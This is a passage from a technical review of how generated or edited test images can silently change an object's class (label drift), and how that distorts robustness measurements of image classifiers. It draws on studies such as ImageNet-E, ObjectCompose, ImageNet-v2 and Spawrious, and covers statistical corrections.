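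An edit can even make a wrong label correct. If a photograph of an Eskimo dog is mislabeled "Siberian husky" and the generator turns the dog into a Siberian husky, a classifier that identifies both dogs correctly is marked wrong on the original and right on the edited image.

### Why searching for failures finds changed labels

Many researchers generate edited pictures to find the ones a classifier gets wrong, and care less about its average accuracy. Drift is a bigger problem for this kind of search. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edited pictures have drifted and the classifier never gives the nominal label for them. It also gets 5% of the other 980 wrong, which is 49 pictures. The search then returns 69 failures, and 20 of them (29%) are label changes, even though only 2% of the edited pictures had drifted.

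If *e* is the error rate on valid pictures, the share of apparent failures that are really label changes is

*d*(1 − *b*) / [*d*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *d*)*e*]

This share grows as classifiers improve. At an error rate of 20%, the same 20 drifted pictures would be about 9% of the failures. At an error rate of 1%, they would be 67%, so most of the recorded failures would be correct answers.

The problem gets worse if the tester tries many scenes and reports the one with the most failures. Suppose the classifier's true error rate is 5% in each of 50 scenes, but in one of them the generator draws the wrong breed 20% of the time. Again taking *b* as zero, the apparent error rate in that scene is 24%, so the tester reports it. About 83% of those apparent errors are label changes. The tester has selected the scene where the generator is least accurate, even though the classifier performs equally well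 in all of them.

In LANCE, Prabhu and colleagues group similar caption edits and pick out the groups that most change the classifier's confidence in the nominal label. Any edits that switch the breed should change that confidence a lot, so they are likely to rank near the top.

The same thing happens on ordinary photographs. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top classifiers made on a subset of ImageNet, where the best of them were more than 97% accurate. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes, involving under 1.5% of the images, were correct answers scored as wrong. But human reviewers found about 40% of the mistakes obviously wrong.

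Northcutt and colleagues use this effect to find bad labels. Their algorithm flags images on which a classifier gives much more probability to another class than to the labelled one, and a search for confident failures uses nearly the same criterion. Experts found a fault with 41.4% of the labels it flagged and 16.0% of those it didn't, a ratio of 2.6. For labels that simply needed replacing with another class, the closest match to a change of breed, the figures were 17.7% and 3.2%, a ratio of about 5.5.

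Having someone look at every failure before reporting it would also be a quick safeguard. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image. At that speed, one person could check the 69 failures in the example in under an hour and a half. That would be enough to remove drifted images from the list of failures, but it wouldn't measure *d*, because some drifted images may be among those counted as correct.

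### Correcting the score

The most complete remedy is to relabel each edited picture to match what it now shows and score the classifier again. Northcutt and colleagues do this for photographs: they replace a wrong label where people agree on the right one and remove the image where they don't. The method assumes that the annotators can identify breeds, which is doubtful for ordinary paid workers. On the flagged images that both workers and experts saw, the workers replaced the label more often (24.7% against 17.7%) and were less likely to say that neither of the two labels offered was right. Even the experts at first agreed on only 77% of the images.

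Rescoring also changes what the comparison measures, because the edited set now contains 900 retrievers and 100 huskies, while the original set contains 1,000 retrievers. If huskies are easier to recognise than retrievers, accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to how the classifier handles snow. Rescoring is better for measuring how often the classifier is right about these pictures than for measuring how much the snow lowers its accuracy.

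To measure how much the snow itself lowers accuracy, it is better to remove the drifted pictures and calculate the label-preserved drop. This also excludes pictures where the edit left the animal shapeless or erased it. The method assumes that people or programs remove pictures because the class has changed, not because the picture is hard to classify. The result applies only to photographs that kept their class after the edit, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle the others in real snow.

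Sometimes a tester knows roughly how many pictures drifted but not which ones. She can still put limits on the label-preserved drop. At one extreme, the classifier was right about every drifting dog before the edit and never gives the nominal label afterwards. At the other, it was wrong about all of them before and gives the nominal label every time afterwards. The label-preserved drop must therefore lie between

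(measured drop − *d*) / (1 − *d*) and (measured drop + *d*) / (1 − *d*)

In the first example, with a measured drop of 10.6 points and 10% drift, these limits are 0.7 and 22.9 points. The range is wide, but it requires only one edit for each photograph and no assumptions about the classifier. If the drift share is as large as the measured drop, the figures don't establish that the classifier lost any accuracy on valid pictures. For some classifiers, the drop measured on LANCE is close to the drift share, if raters were right that about 5% of its pictures had lost their label. Knowing more about *b* would narrow the range considerably, and a small sample of checked pictures is enough to estimate *b*.

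### Combining a few hand labels with many automatic ones

Hand-checking 10,000 pictures is expensive, and an automatic breed checker makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two. The checker labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the sample shows how far off the checker is on average. To estimate the drift share, let *Y* be 1 if a person says a picture has drifted and *f* be 1 if the checker says so. With *n* hand-checked pictures and *N* others,

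estimate = (average of *f* over the *N* pictures) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* pictures)

Suppose the checker flags 12.5% of 10,000 pictures. People look at 400 more and find that 40 have drifted. The checker caught 32 of those 40 and also flagged 18 valid pictures, so it counted 50 where it should have counted 40, an excess of 2.5 points. The corrected estimate is 10%. Its 95% confidence interval is

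estimate ± 1.96 × √(*σ*²_{f−Y} / *n* + *σ*²_f / *N*)

where *σ*²_{f−Y} is the variance of the checker's errors and *σ*²_f the variance of its answers. This comes to about ±2.6 points, compared with ±2.9 from the 400 hand labels alone. To get the narrower interval by hand, people would have to check about 520 pictures. So a fairly good checker saves around 120 labels here, which is helpful but not dramatic.

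If the checker caught only half of the drifted pictures and flagged 10% of the valid ones, the interval would widen to ±3.7 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the checker. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by multiplying the checker's answers by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 0 leaves only the hand labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even when the automatic labels are biased.

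The label-preserved drop takes one more step. Let *p* be 1 if an edited picture still shows its class, and let *o* and *e* be 1 if the classifier was right before and after the edit. Then

label-preserved drop = average of *p*(*o* − *e*) / average of *p*

The scoring script already has *o* and *e* for every picture, so people only need to supply *p*. The tester can estimate the numerator and denominator the same way as the drift share, though the interval for the ratio requires another calculation.

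All this depends on how the tester picks the sample. The basic method of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires the hand-labelled pictures and the rest to come from the same distribution, so the tester can't use a sample made up of the classifier's failures, or use beach scenes to estimate how the checker performs in snow. The checker must also have been trained on data other than the hand-labelled pictures. If those are the only pictures available for training, the tester can use the method Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, which they found consistently more powerful than setting aside part of the sample for training. Neither method corrects human labelling errors, so if people mistake malamutes for Siberian huskies, the estimate will include that error.

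### A precedent from ImageNet

Researchers have traced most of one well-known accuracy drop to the way a test set was built. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of photographs, ImageNet-v2, by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored an average of 11.7 points lower on it than on the original, according to *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020).

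Recht's team had tried to make the two sets equally clear. For each photograph they measured the *selection frequency*, the share of annotators who agreed that it showed the labelled class, and they chose new photographs whose frequencies matched the old ones. But they had only about ten annotators per photograph, so each frequency was a noisy estimate. The new candidates came from a web search and were generally less clear than ImageNet's photographs, which had already been screened. A high frequency was therefore more likely to overstate the clarity of a new candidate than that of an ImageNet photograph.

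Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins. If you flip each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times, a few will land heads every time. Those few have the same record as two-headed coins, and only new flips will show that they are fair.

They therefore collected new judgements from 40 annotators per photograph. In the original measurements, the new set had a slightly higher selection frequency than the original set, at 73% against 71%, but in the new measurements it had a lower one, at 80.7% against 85.2%. They then split the accuracy drop, much as we split the measured drop above, into a part due to the difference in selection frequency and a part that remains after removing it. Reweighting the new set to match the remeasured frequencies reduced the drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. A standard correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6, and a fitted statistical model to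 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. The exact figure depends on the method, but by all three estimates, at least half of the drop comes from how the photographs were selected.

A low selection frequency doesn't always mean a wrong label, since the object may just be hard to make out. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often generators change a breed. Filtering images by a score can also inflate that score. In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues selected photographs using half of the original annotations and held out the rest. The half used for selection overstated the true frequency by 2 to 3 points. The same bias would affect a tester who discards edits with low CLIP scores and then cites the high scores of the remaining ones as proof that the dogs are still retrievers. She needs a check that doesn't rely on those scores, preferably by people who know the breeds.

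## Experiments that vary how the class is specified or hold the object fixed

Checking pictures one by one shows which labels have become wrong. A tester can also look for label drift by changing how she makes the pictures. She can ask for the same scene but describe the class to the generator differently, or she can keep the object, such as a dog, from the original photograph and let the generator paint only its surroundings. If the accuracy drop changes a lot, the scene wasn't the only cause.

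### A learned word for each class

Vendrow and colleagues changed how the prompt specifies the class. They learned their class tokens by *textual inversion*, a technique for teaching a generator a new word from example pictures. For golden retrievers, the program takes an ImageNet training photograph, adds random noise to it, and has Stable Diffusion estimate the noise with a prompt such as "a photo of a S", where S is a made-up word. It then adjusts the vector that stands for S to make the estimate more accurate. The rest of the generator stays frozen. After 3,000 such steps, the vector approximates

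*v*_class = the *v* that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(*z*_t, *t*, "a photo of a *v*")‖²

Here ε is the added noise, *z*_t is the noisy picture, *t* is the noise level and ε_θ is the generator's estimate of the noise. Vendrow and colleagues did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and named the result ImageNet\*. To get a retriever in snow, a tester writes "a photo of a S in the snow".

DreamBooth, another way of training a generator to depict a new subject, changes the weights of the whole generator. According to Vendrow and colleagues, this can capture the subject better but may make the generator worse at depicting subjects it could already generate. In a test that varies the scene, the affected subjects could include parts of the scene, such as snow.

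Vendrow and colleagues checked the images by showing them to paid online workers in grids of 48. Five workers saw each grid and marked either every image that contained a given class or every image that showed a given change. The changes were night, beach, snow, the colour blue, and a sketch style. The grids held images that were generated, found by web search, or retrieved from LAION's captioned images, with ImageNet photographs mixed in as a control.

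Workers found both the class and the requested change more often in the generated pictures than in the web search results. Pictures from the LAION search showed the requested change about as often, but more often lacked the object. So a search for an unusual combination can also return the wrong object, and labeling the results with the search term creates the same kind of error as a drifting generator.

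The workers saw only one class name at a time, as in the original ImageNet labelling. They would probably notice a husky among golden retrievers but could easily miss a malamute among Siberian huskies.

### The plate experiment

The most informative use of the class tokens concerns plates. Vendrow and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on several kinds of generated picture.

| How the prompt names the class | Picture requested | Accuracy |
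|---|---|---|
| Class token | A plate | 90% |
| Class token | A plate in the grass | 75% |
| Class token | An empty plate | 6% |
| Plain class name | A plate in the grass | 2% |

The 2% in the last row mostly reflects the missing food. Plates drawn from the plain name are nearly all empty, with or without grass, and removing the food lowers recognition by 84 points even without grass. The class token produces plates with food on them, like ImageNet's own, and grass lowers recognition of those plates by only 15 points. A tester who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that grass makes plates almost unrecognisable.

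We can put rough limits on the effect of grass. The pictures in the last row score 88 points below those in the first. Grass accounts for 15 of those points if we add it before removing the food (90% to 75%), but only 4 if we remove the food first (6% to 2%). This assumes that the plain name and the token produce plates that differ only in whether they hold food, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

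The token came from pictures of plates with food, so asking for an "empty" plate could also have caused some other problem. To confirm that emptiness was the cause, Vendrow and colleagues photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran the classifier on them. This check doesn't depend on a generator, though it provides no accuracy figure.

The classifier really is bad at recognising empty plates, so it would be a mistake to blame the grass. Removing pictures that no longer show their class wouldn't have prevented that mistake, because the missing food is a confounding shift and the pictures still show plates.

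In further examples from Vendrow and colleagues, the classifier did badly on Stable Diffusion's plain-name pictures whichever change they requested. A baseline of plain-name plates from the same generator, in no particular scene, would therefore have shown a tester that accuracy was low before she added the grass. If she had compared the plain-name plates in grass with real ImageNet photographs instead, she would have attributed the whole difference to the scene.

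The same comparison for golden retrievers could reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier scores 85% on images of retrievers in snow generated from a class token and 60% on those generated from the plain name. The plain name may have produced huskies, which would be label drift, or real retrievers with much paler coats than ImageNet's, which would be a confounding shift. Someone would have to look at the images to tell which had happened.

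### How many pictures pass the filter in each scene

Vendrow and colleagues used the tokens to build a benchmark of 23 changes, including backgrounds, weather, lighting, colours and art styles. They kept a picture only if its CLIP encoding was close enough to both the class name and the requested change. The share they kept varied widely.

| Scene in the prompt | Pictures kept |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
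| Bright sunlight | 89.9% |
| Grass | 80.3% |
| Rocks | 76.6% |
| Snow | 73.2% |
| Forest | 67.3% |
| Road | 64.5% |
| Beach | 62.9% |
| Night | 61.1% |
| Water | 60.1% |
| Fog | 59.3% |
| Rain | 48.3% |

The filter rejected 26.8% of the snow pictures, compared with 7.4% of the pictures with no scene. The difference of 19.4 points is not a drift rate, because the snow pictures had to show snow as well as pass the class check, while the pictures with no scene had to pass only the class check. A perfect golden retriever on a lawn with no snow would therefore be rejected. The filter might also miss some drift, because a husky could pass as a golden retriever if CLIP's encoding of it is close enough to the class name. In addition, the figures cover all 1,000 classes, many of which are much more unusual in snow than a retriever is.

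The table also doesn't rank the scenes by difficulty, because Vendrow and colleagues chose a separate CLIP threshold for each scene by looking at sample pictures. A low share for rain may partly reflect a strict threshold.

The generated objects appear to be unusually typical of their classes. A fifth of ImageNet's validation photographs would fail the class threshold, yet more than nine in ten of the generated pictures with no scene pass it. CLIP therefore matches the generated pictures to their class names better than it matches real photographs. If the generator draws highly typical retrievers both with and without snow, the comparison is still fair, but the result may not apply to ordinary retrievers.

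To calculate the accuracy drop for a scene, Vendrow and colleagues included only classes with at least five pictures left. They compared the average accuracy on those classes in the scene with the average on the same classes with no scene. This prevents a change in the mix of classes from looking like an effect of the scene. But a breed that the generator almost never drew acceptably in snow would be missing from the snow score, even though it would be among the most interesting for a study of drift.

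They also examined what they call the slope, which is how much a classifier's accuracy on a scene rises when its accuracy without the scene rises by one point. Label drift should reduce the slope. If 10% of the pictures carry a wrong label, a classifier that improves by one point on valid pictures improves by 0.9 points on the whole set. If better classifiers also give the nominal label less often on the drifted pictures, the slope is lower still.

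The results don't support using a low slope as a sign of drift. Vendrow and colleagues found lower slopes for changes of lighting than for changes of background, with colours in between. For example, "studio lighting" and "in the water" caused similar average drops in accuracy, but improvements in ordinary accuracy helped less with studio lighting. There is no obvious reason why studio lighting should change an object's class more often than water does, so something else is probably lowering the slopes for lighting.

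### Do class tokens stop drift?

A class token should make some kinds of drift less likely. A golden retriever's token comes from the classifier's training images of the breed, so it can specify the coat and face more precisely than the name does. Vendrow and colleagues say that a token can reproduce a breed even when the generator doesn't connect that breed with any verbal description. That would help most with rare breeds, whose names may have appeared in few of the generator's training captions.

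But textual inversion doesn't train the token to preserve the class when the scene changes. The training prompts are neutral, such as "a photo of a S", so training doesn't penalise the generator for drawing a more husky-like dog when a later prompt adds "in the snow". The generator's weights are also unchanged, so it keeps any link it has learned between snow and huskies. The token can outweigh that link only by being stronger evidence for the retriever.

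The token may also encode the scenes in the training photographs. The program reduces the noise error over the whole picture, and a vector that predicts the lawn as well as the dog reduces it further. The token for Siberian huskies may then include some snow, and the token for golden retrievers some grass. This could make it harder to generate a retriever in snow, or create the kind of conflict that sometimes damages objects. Vendrow and colleagues don't separate these effects.

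A class token also specifies whatever the dataset contains under a name, including mislabelled pictures. As we saw, many training pictures labelled "tiger cat" show tigers. A token learned from them could produce a picture of a tiger, and the classifier trained on the same pictures might well label it "tiger cat". The scoring script would count that wrong label as correct.

Vendrow and colleagues tried their method on two fine-grained datasets, Oxford-IIIT Pet, which contains cat and dog breeds, and FGVC-Aircraft, which contains aircraft models. They started every class in the pet dataset from the word "pet" and every aircraft class from "airplane", so all the details that distinguished one breed from another had to come from the photographs. They show example results in several scenes, as they do for ImageNet's golden retrievers, but don't measure how often the breed stayed correct.

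The crowd study gives indirect evidence that tokens don't solve the problem. Filtering the generated pictures with CLIP increased the share of workers who recognised the intended class, so the unfiltered set must have contained some pictures in which the class was missing or hard to see. It isn't clear how many of those showed a sibling class. A direct test would be to generate the same breeds in the same scenes, once from their names and once from their tokens, and have breed experts identify the dogs.

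### Keeping the original object in place

A tester can rule out most label drift by keeping the original animal in each edited picture. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this for 4,352 photographs from 373 animal classes. Each photograph already had a *mask* marking the pixels that belong to the animal. The dataset has 11 edited versions of each photograph, 47,872 pictures in all. Five versions change the background, and the others change the animal's size, position or direction.

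To change a background, the program adds noise to the photograph and has a diffusion model remove it step by step. After each step, it overwrites the region of the animal with a copy of the original animal that has the right amount of noise for that stage:

new picture = *M* × (noisy original) + (1 − *M*) × (generated picture)

The mask *M* is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere. At the last step the copy contains almost no noise, so the animal's pixels end up almost unchanged. Because the program uses the copy throughout, not just at the end, the model can fit the background to the animal as it generates the image.

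The diffusion model gets no text prompt, so a tester can't ask it for snow. Li and colleagues instead steer it towards simpler or more complex textures. They measure complexity by splitting the image into waves of different frequencies and adding up their strengths. Another version takes backgrounds from other ImageNet photographs, and another searches for a background that misleads a classifier. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for ResNet-50 and for a stronger classifier, ConvNeXt-B.

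| What happens to the background | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added and removed, no other change | 1.97 | 0.69 |
| Simpler texture | 7.30 | 3.75 |
| More complex texture | 13.35 | 4.86 |
| Taken from another photograph | 13.34 | 6.04 |
| Chosen to mislead a classifier | 29.92 | 16.49 |

The average drop for more complex textures was 9.23 points across the classifiers that Li and colleagues tested. A changed breed can't explain this drop, since the animal is practically the same in both pictures. The first row shows that adding and removing noise does little harm by itself. When Li and colleagues repeated the work on a larger set of 10,919 photographs from 919 classes, background changes caused an average drop of 12.22 points.

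Li and colleagues expected animals to be easier to see against backgrounds with simpler textures, but ResNet-50 still lost 7.30 points. Perhaps the edit removed useful clues from the original background, such as water behind a duck. It may also have left odd traces around the animal that the first row doesn't measure, because the background hardly changes there.

Some animals also become harder to see even though their pixels stay the same. The black widow spider lost 47 points, and Li and colleagues found that animals with thin limbs on plain backgrounds were especially vulnerable. A busy texture could easily hide a spider's legs. The label is still right, but a person might also find the spider harder to recognise.

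Keeping the object fixed doesn't always leave only one reasonable label. In one extra test, Li and colleagues put animals against a leopard pattern, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 35.52 points. "Leopard" is an ImageNet class, so a classifier that gives that answer is responding to something in the picture. Backgrounds taken from other photographs may cause a similar problem if they still contain part of the original object. A tester should check the background for other classes as well as checking the object.

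Li and colleagues have some evidence that the weakness matters outside their own pictures. They trained a ResNet-50 with randomly replaced backgrounds, using the 8,781 training images that had masks. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 77.48% to 79.00%. An editing artefact would be unlikely to produce that gain, though some of it may come from more varied training pictures rather than less reliance on backgrounds.

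### Cutting out objects and pasting them

An earlier way to preserve the object is to cut it out of one photograph and paste it into another. Xiao and colleagues built the ImageNet-9 dataset this way for *Noise or Signal*, a study of how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. Li and colleagues argue that pasting leaves obvious artefacts, so a classifier may fail because the picture looks unnatural.

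The *Fréchet inception distance* measures how far one collection of pictures is from another in the features of a neural network, and a lower figure means that the collections are more alike. The distance from ImageNet is 34.99 for ImageNet-9 and 15.57 for ImageNet-E with random backgrounds. In a separate test of resized animals, simple pasting gave a distance of 50.64 and blending during the diffusion process gave 32.59. Blending evidently produces more natural pictures by this measure, but the figure describes whole collections and can't be used to check whether a particular dog has a strange outline.

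ImageNet-9 also uses broad classes, so it can show that backgrounds affect recognition at that level, but it can't measure how they affect confusion between two breeds of dog.

Vendrow and colleagues mention a compromise in which the program pastes an object onto a background and uses the result to guide Stable Diffusion. This should give more natural edges and lighting. It also lets Stable Diffusion redraw the object, so the tester has to check a dog's breed again.

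### Repainting everything outside a mask

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) gives the tester more control over the scene than ImageNet-E does. One model produces a mask of the object in a photograph, and another writes a caption. A version of Stable Diffusion trained to fill in missing regions then paints a new background from a prompt, which can be the caption or any other description the tester writes.

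This method probably preserves the object less strictly than ImageNet-E does. In the last step Malik and colleagues describe, the compressed code for the whole picture is turned back into pixels, and they don't describe copying the original dog back in. The dog should look almost the same, but small details such as the rims of its eyes could change. A tester who works with breeds can fix this by pasting the original pixels back inside the mask, though this may make the edge more visible.

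Malik and colleagues started with about 30,000 validation photographs that seven classifiers mostly got right. They removed pictures without a clear boundary between object and background, and then those with poor masks, which left 5,505 photographs from 582 classes. To compare their method with others, they used 1,000 of these, two from each of 500 classes. The figures below are averages over the same seven classifiers.

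| Pictures | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 97.71% | |
| ImageNet-E, more complex texture | 95.19% | 2.52 |
| ObjectCompose, prompt with the class name | 94.70% | 3.01 |
| ObjectCompose, prompt with the original caption | 91.08% | 6.63 |
| LANCE, changed background | 85.38% | 12.33 |
| ObjectCompose, coloured background | 83.37% | 14.34 |
| ObjectCompose, textured background | 81.55% | 16.16 |

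The ImageNet-E edit causes a drop of only 2.52 points here, compared with the 9.23 that Li and colleagues reported. The two studies used different classifiers and different photographs. Malik and colleagues chose pictures that had clear outlines and that these same classifiers could already recognise, and such pictures are probably easier to recognise after an edit too. The size of a drop from a background change therefore depends a good deal on the choice of photographs, even when no object changes class.

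The row with the original caption is a useful control because the generator repaints the background, but the prompt describes the scene that was already there. The drop of 6.63 points suggests that repainting has a substantial effect even without a deliberate change of scene. Some of the drop may come from captions that leave out an important part of the original background.

The figures for colours and textures are somewhat inflated, because Malik and colleagues tried four prompts of each kind and reported the worst. Their results for all 5,505 photographs show how much this matters. Plain red, green and blue backgrounds cost between 10.3 and 10.5 points, while the "colorful" background that they chose for the main comparison cost 13.06. The original caption cost 6.12. A plain coloured background therefore costs only about 4 points more than repainting the same scene. (The colour prompts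 don't mention the object, unlike most captions, so this isn't a perfect comparison.)

The accuracy of CLIP models rose from 77.43% to 81.59% when the prompt included the class name. The original object was still there, so the new background must have provided extra clues to its class. Malik and colleagues suggest that this happens because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder. A tester who wants to measure the effect of snow should therefore describe only the snow in the background prompt. If she adds "golden retriever", the generator may add retriever-like features around the dog, or even a second retriever.

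### Direct evidence that whole-picture edits change the object

Malik and colleagues also used masks to find out why LANCE lowers accuracy. They hid the backgrounds of the original photographs and of the LANCE versions, leaving only the objects visible. If LANCE had changed only the background, accuracy on the two sets should have been about the same. It was 84.35% for the originals and 71.57% for the edited versions.

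That gap of 12.78 points is about as large as the 12.33-point drop for the complete pictures, though the two numbers don't have to match, because hiding the background makes every picture harder. The objects had clearly changed in a way that affected the classifiers, and these changes may account for much of the apparent effect of the background.

The harm seems to come from editing the picture to match a new caption. The reconstruction step is probably not the cause, since ResNet-50 did as well on the photographs that Prabhu and colleagues rebuilt without changing the caption as it did on the originals.

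It is still unclear how many objects changed class and how many were only distorted. The mask may also cut off part of an object that moved or grew during the edit. Malik and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, on photographs they had selected for clean outlines. Even so, of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring unwanted changes to the object separately from changes to the scene.

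The same method would work well for breeds. A tester could cut the dogs out of the edited pictures and show them to breed experts on a grey background. The experts would then judge the dogs by their appearance, without snow leading them to expect a husky.

### Recent methods that protect the outline

In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term *edits leakage* for changes that spread beyond the area the user wanted to alter. They test models that label every pixel, so each object's outline must stay in place for the original labels to fit the edited picture. They restrict edits with masks and add ControlNet, a network that keeps the generator close to a given layout. They then discard poor pictures and use a second model to exclude doubtful regions from the score.

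Yin and colleagues assume that an animal's shape stays fairly constant within a class while its colour and texture vary. That assumption is reasonable for cats in general, but not for telling golden retrievers from huskies. A method that keeps the outline and lets the coat change could turn one breed into another, and the edit would still meet the method's definition of correct.

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of 90 objects, including a golden retriever, and gave each object a made-up name. For the background test, they generated an unsuitable scene, such as a pub behind a humpback whale, and faded it in over 20 levels of increasing opacity. They then asked vision-language models whether the original and the changed picture could have the same name.

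Changing the background barely affected the models' ratings, while removing or adding parts of the object affected them a lot. This is compatible with the drops on ImageNet-E because the tasks differ. The models saw the original object next to the changed version and only had to decide whether one name could cover both, whereas an ImageNet classifier sees one picture and has to choose among 1,000 names, including many similar breeds.

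The gradual change is also useful for testing classifiers, because the tester can see at what point the classifier's answer changes as the snow becomes more visible. This works only if the dog stays exactly the same throughout. If the snowy picture contains a slightly different dog and the program fades in the whole picture, the new dog will appear along with the snow.

Tür and colleagues used recent Google image generators, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They checked 100 of the more complex edits by hand and judged 18% to be noisy or otherwise undesirable. That figure covers changes of shape, style and texture as well as background, so it isn't an error rate for context edits. They also remark that familiar objects were the hardest to alter, perhaps because the generator tends to reproduce their usual appearance. If so, newer generators might be less likely to change a retriever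 by accident, but the remark is about changes the researchers requested.

### What the remaining drop means

If the original dog is intact and still visible, its class hasn't changed. The nominal label is as accurate as it was on the source photograph, so label drift can't account for the drop. The tester has shown that the classifier's prediction depends on something other than the dog's pixels, but not yet that it depends on the snow.

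The edge of the mask around the dog is one possible cause. If the mask is too tight, it cuts off the tips of the ears or the long fur on the tail, which help to identify the breed. If it is too loose, it leaves a strip of green lawn around a dog that is supposed to be standing in snow. Fur makes these errors hard to avoid because the background shows through between the hairs.

The light may also be wrong. A dog photographed on a summer lawn has warm sunlight on its back and a faint green reflection on its belly. Snow would reflect white light from below. An editor that places the dog on snow but preserves its pixels also preserves the summer light, producing a picture that a camera would never produce. Changing the light on the dog would make the picture more realistic but would alter the pixels that the method is supposed to preserve.

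Scale can also lower accuracy. A tester may shrink the dog to fit a wide snowfield, and Li and colleagues found that shrinking an animal to 5% of the picture reduced accuracy by an average of 18.34 points, about twice the average drop from a more complex background. Even if the dog stays the same size in the picture, the generator may add trees beside it that make it look as small as a cat or as large as a horse.

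All these problems probably make the drop larger than it would be in real snow. But deep snow also hides a dog's paws and may leave snow on its face, and an editor that keeps every pixel of a dog photographed on a lawn can't reproduce either effect. The measured drop could therefore be too small for heavy snow.

The tester can separate the effect of snow from the effect of the editing by moving the same dogs to a different lawn. The edges and masks will be about as bad as in the snow pictures, though the light may fit better. Any extra loss of accuracy in the snow pictures is then more likely to come from the snow itself. ImageNet-E's test with added and removed noise doesn't separate the two effects, because it creates no new background. The ObjectCompose pictures based on the original captions come closer to doing so.

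She can also compare the result with an ordinary edit in which the generator redraws everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy falls by 3 points when the original dogs move to another lawn, by 5 when they move to snow, and by 12 when the generator redraws the whole picture as a snow scene. Snow would account for about 2 points beyond the 3 caused by the editing itself. The further 7-point drop in the redrawn pictures would come mainly from changes to the dogs, provided the two methods produce similar snow.

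Those 7 points could still include both huskies and retrievers with thicker coats, so the tester would need people to identify the breeds. Neither ImageNet-E nor ObjectCompose has a separate snow condition or reports results for dog breeds as a group. The experiment would need only existing tools, someone who can tell a malamute from a Siberian husky, and a few hundred dog photographs with good masks.

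## Which fine-grained categories drift, and in which scenes

A generator can draw the wrong class even when the prompt mentions no scene. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used Google's Imagen to generate ten pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes. Of the 2,000 pictures, 3.95% did not show the requested class, including 1.45% that showed something from a different family, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina (only the ocarina is a wind instrument). The other 2.5% apparently showed something from the right family, so mistakes between closely related classes seem to be more common.

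This is a useful baseline, because if 4% of a tester's snow pictures show the wrong animal, the snow may not be the cause. But the figures are averages over a mixed list of classes, and Wiles and colleagues give no separate rates for dogs, birds or vehicles. The only class they found consistently wrong was the porcupine.

The table lists some pairs of similar classes where the scene might favour one class over the other. The links between scene and class for robins, flies and minivans come from studies discussed below, and the others are assumptions.

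| Classes | What tells them apart | Scene that may favour one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever, Siberian husky | Coat colour, face markings, ears | Snow (husky) |
| Timber wolf, white wolf | Mostly coat colour | Snow (white wolf) |
| Red fox, Arctic fox | Coat colour, length of ears and muzzle | Snow (Arctic fox) |
| Robin, hummingbird | Size, bill, orange breast | Flight (hummingbird) |
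| Fly, bee | Two wings or four, length of antennae | Flowers (bee) |
| Minivan, snowplow | The blade at the front | Snowy road or forest (snowplow) |

### Dog breeds

The largest set of generated dog images in these studies was not checked for breed. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate about 152,000 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis against beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow backgrounds. They built the dataset to test whether classifiers rely on backgrounds, so each breed appears in some scenes during training and in different ones during testing.

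The generator sometimes left the dog out, so Lynch and colleagues ran a captioning model on the pictures and kept those whose captions contained keywords such as "dog". This filter removes pictures without a dog, but it doesn't check the breed, so a picture meant to show a Labrador can pass even if it shows a husky. Lynch and colleagues don't say how many pictures the filter removed.

The filter seems to ensure that almost every picture contains a dog, though not necessarily one of the right breed. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) used SAM3, a model that outlines named objects, to search the pictures for a "dog". SAM3 failed to find one in fewer than 0.1% of them, and in most of those the dog was tiny and far away.

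The fur colours in the prompts could cause some drift whatever the scene. Many prompts ask for black, brown or white fur, and white dachshunds are unusual, so the generator might draw a different breed to get the colour right. Since the same colours appear in every scene, this would add wrong labels without necessarily adding more in snow than on the beach.

Some of Lynch and colleagues' results indirectly limit how common drift could be. In one version of the task, bulldogs and dachshunds share the same two training backgrounds, and Labradors and corgis share another two, so a classifier can't use the scene to tell apart the breeds in a pair. All the classifiers still scored 98% to 99% on new pictures with those backgrounds. They could not have scored so well if the generator had often drawn the other breed in the pair, so such swaps probably affect no more than 1% or 2% of the pictures.

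This argument doesn't cover drift to a breed outside the dataset. If the generator had drawn golden retrievers instead of Labradors, the classifier could still have told them from corgis, and accuracy would have stayed high. The argument also doesn't cover a swap between a dachshund and a Labrador, which never share a background in this version.

That swap affects how to interpret another result. In the hardest version, where each breed has its own scene, Labradors appear mostly in snow during training, and dachshunds appear in snow during testing. The most common error was calling a dachshund a Labrador. Lynch and colleagues attribute this to the snow, which is the most likely explanation, but the same error would occur if the generator had drawn Labradors when asked for dachshunds in snow.

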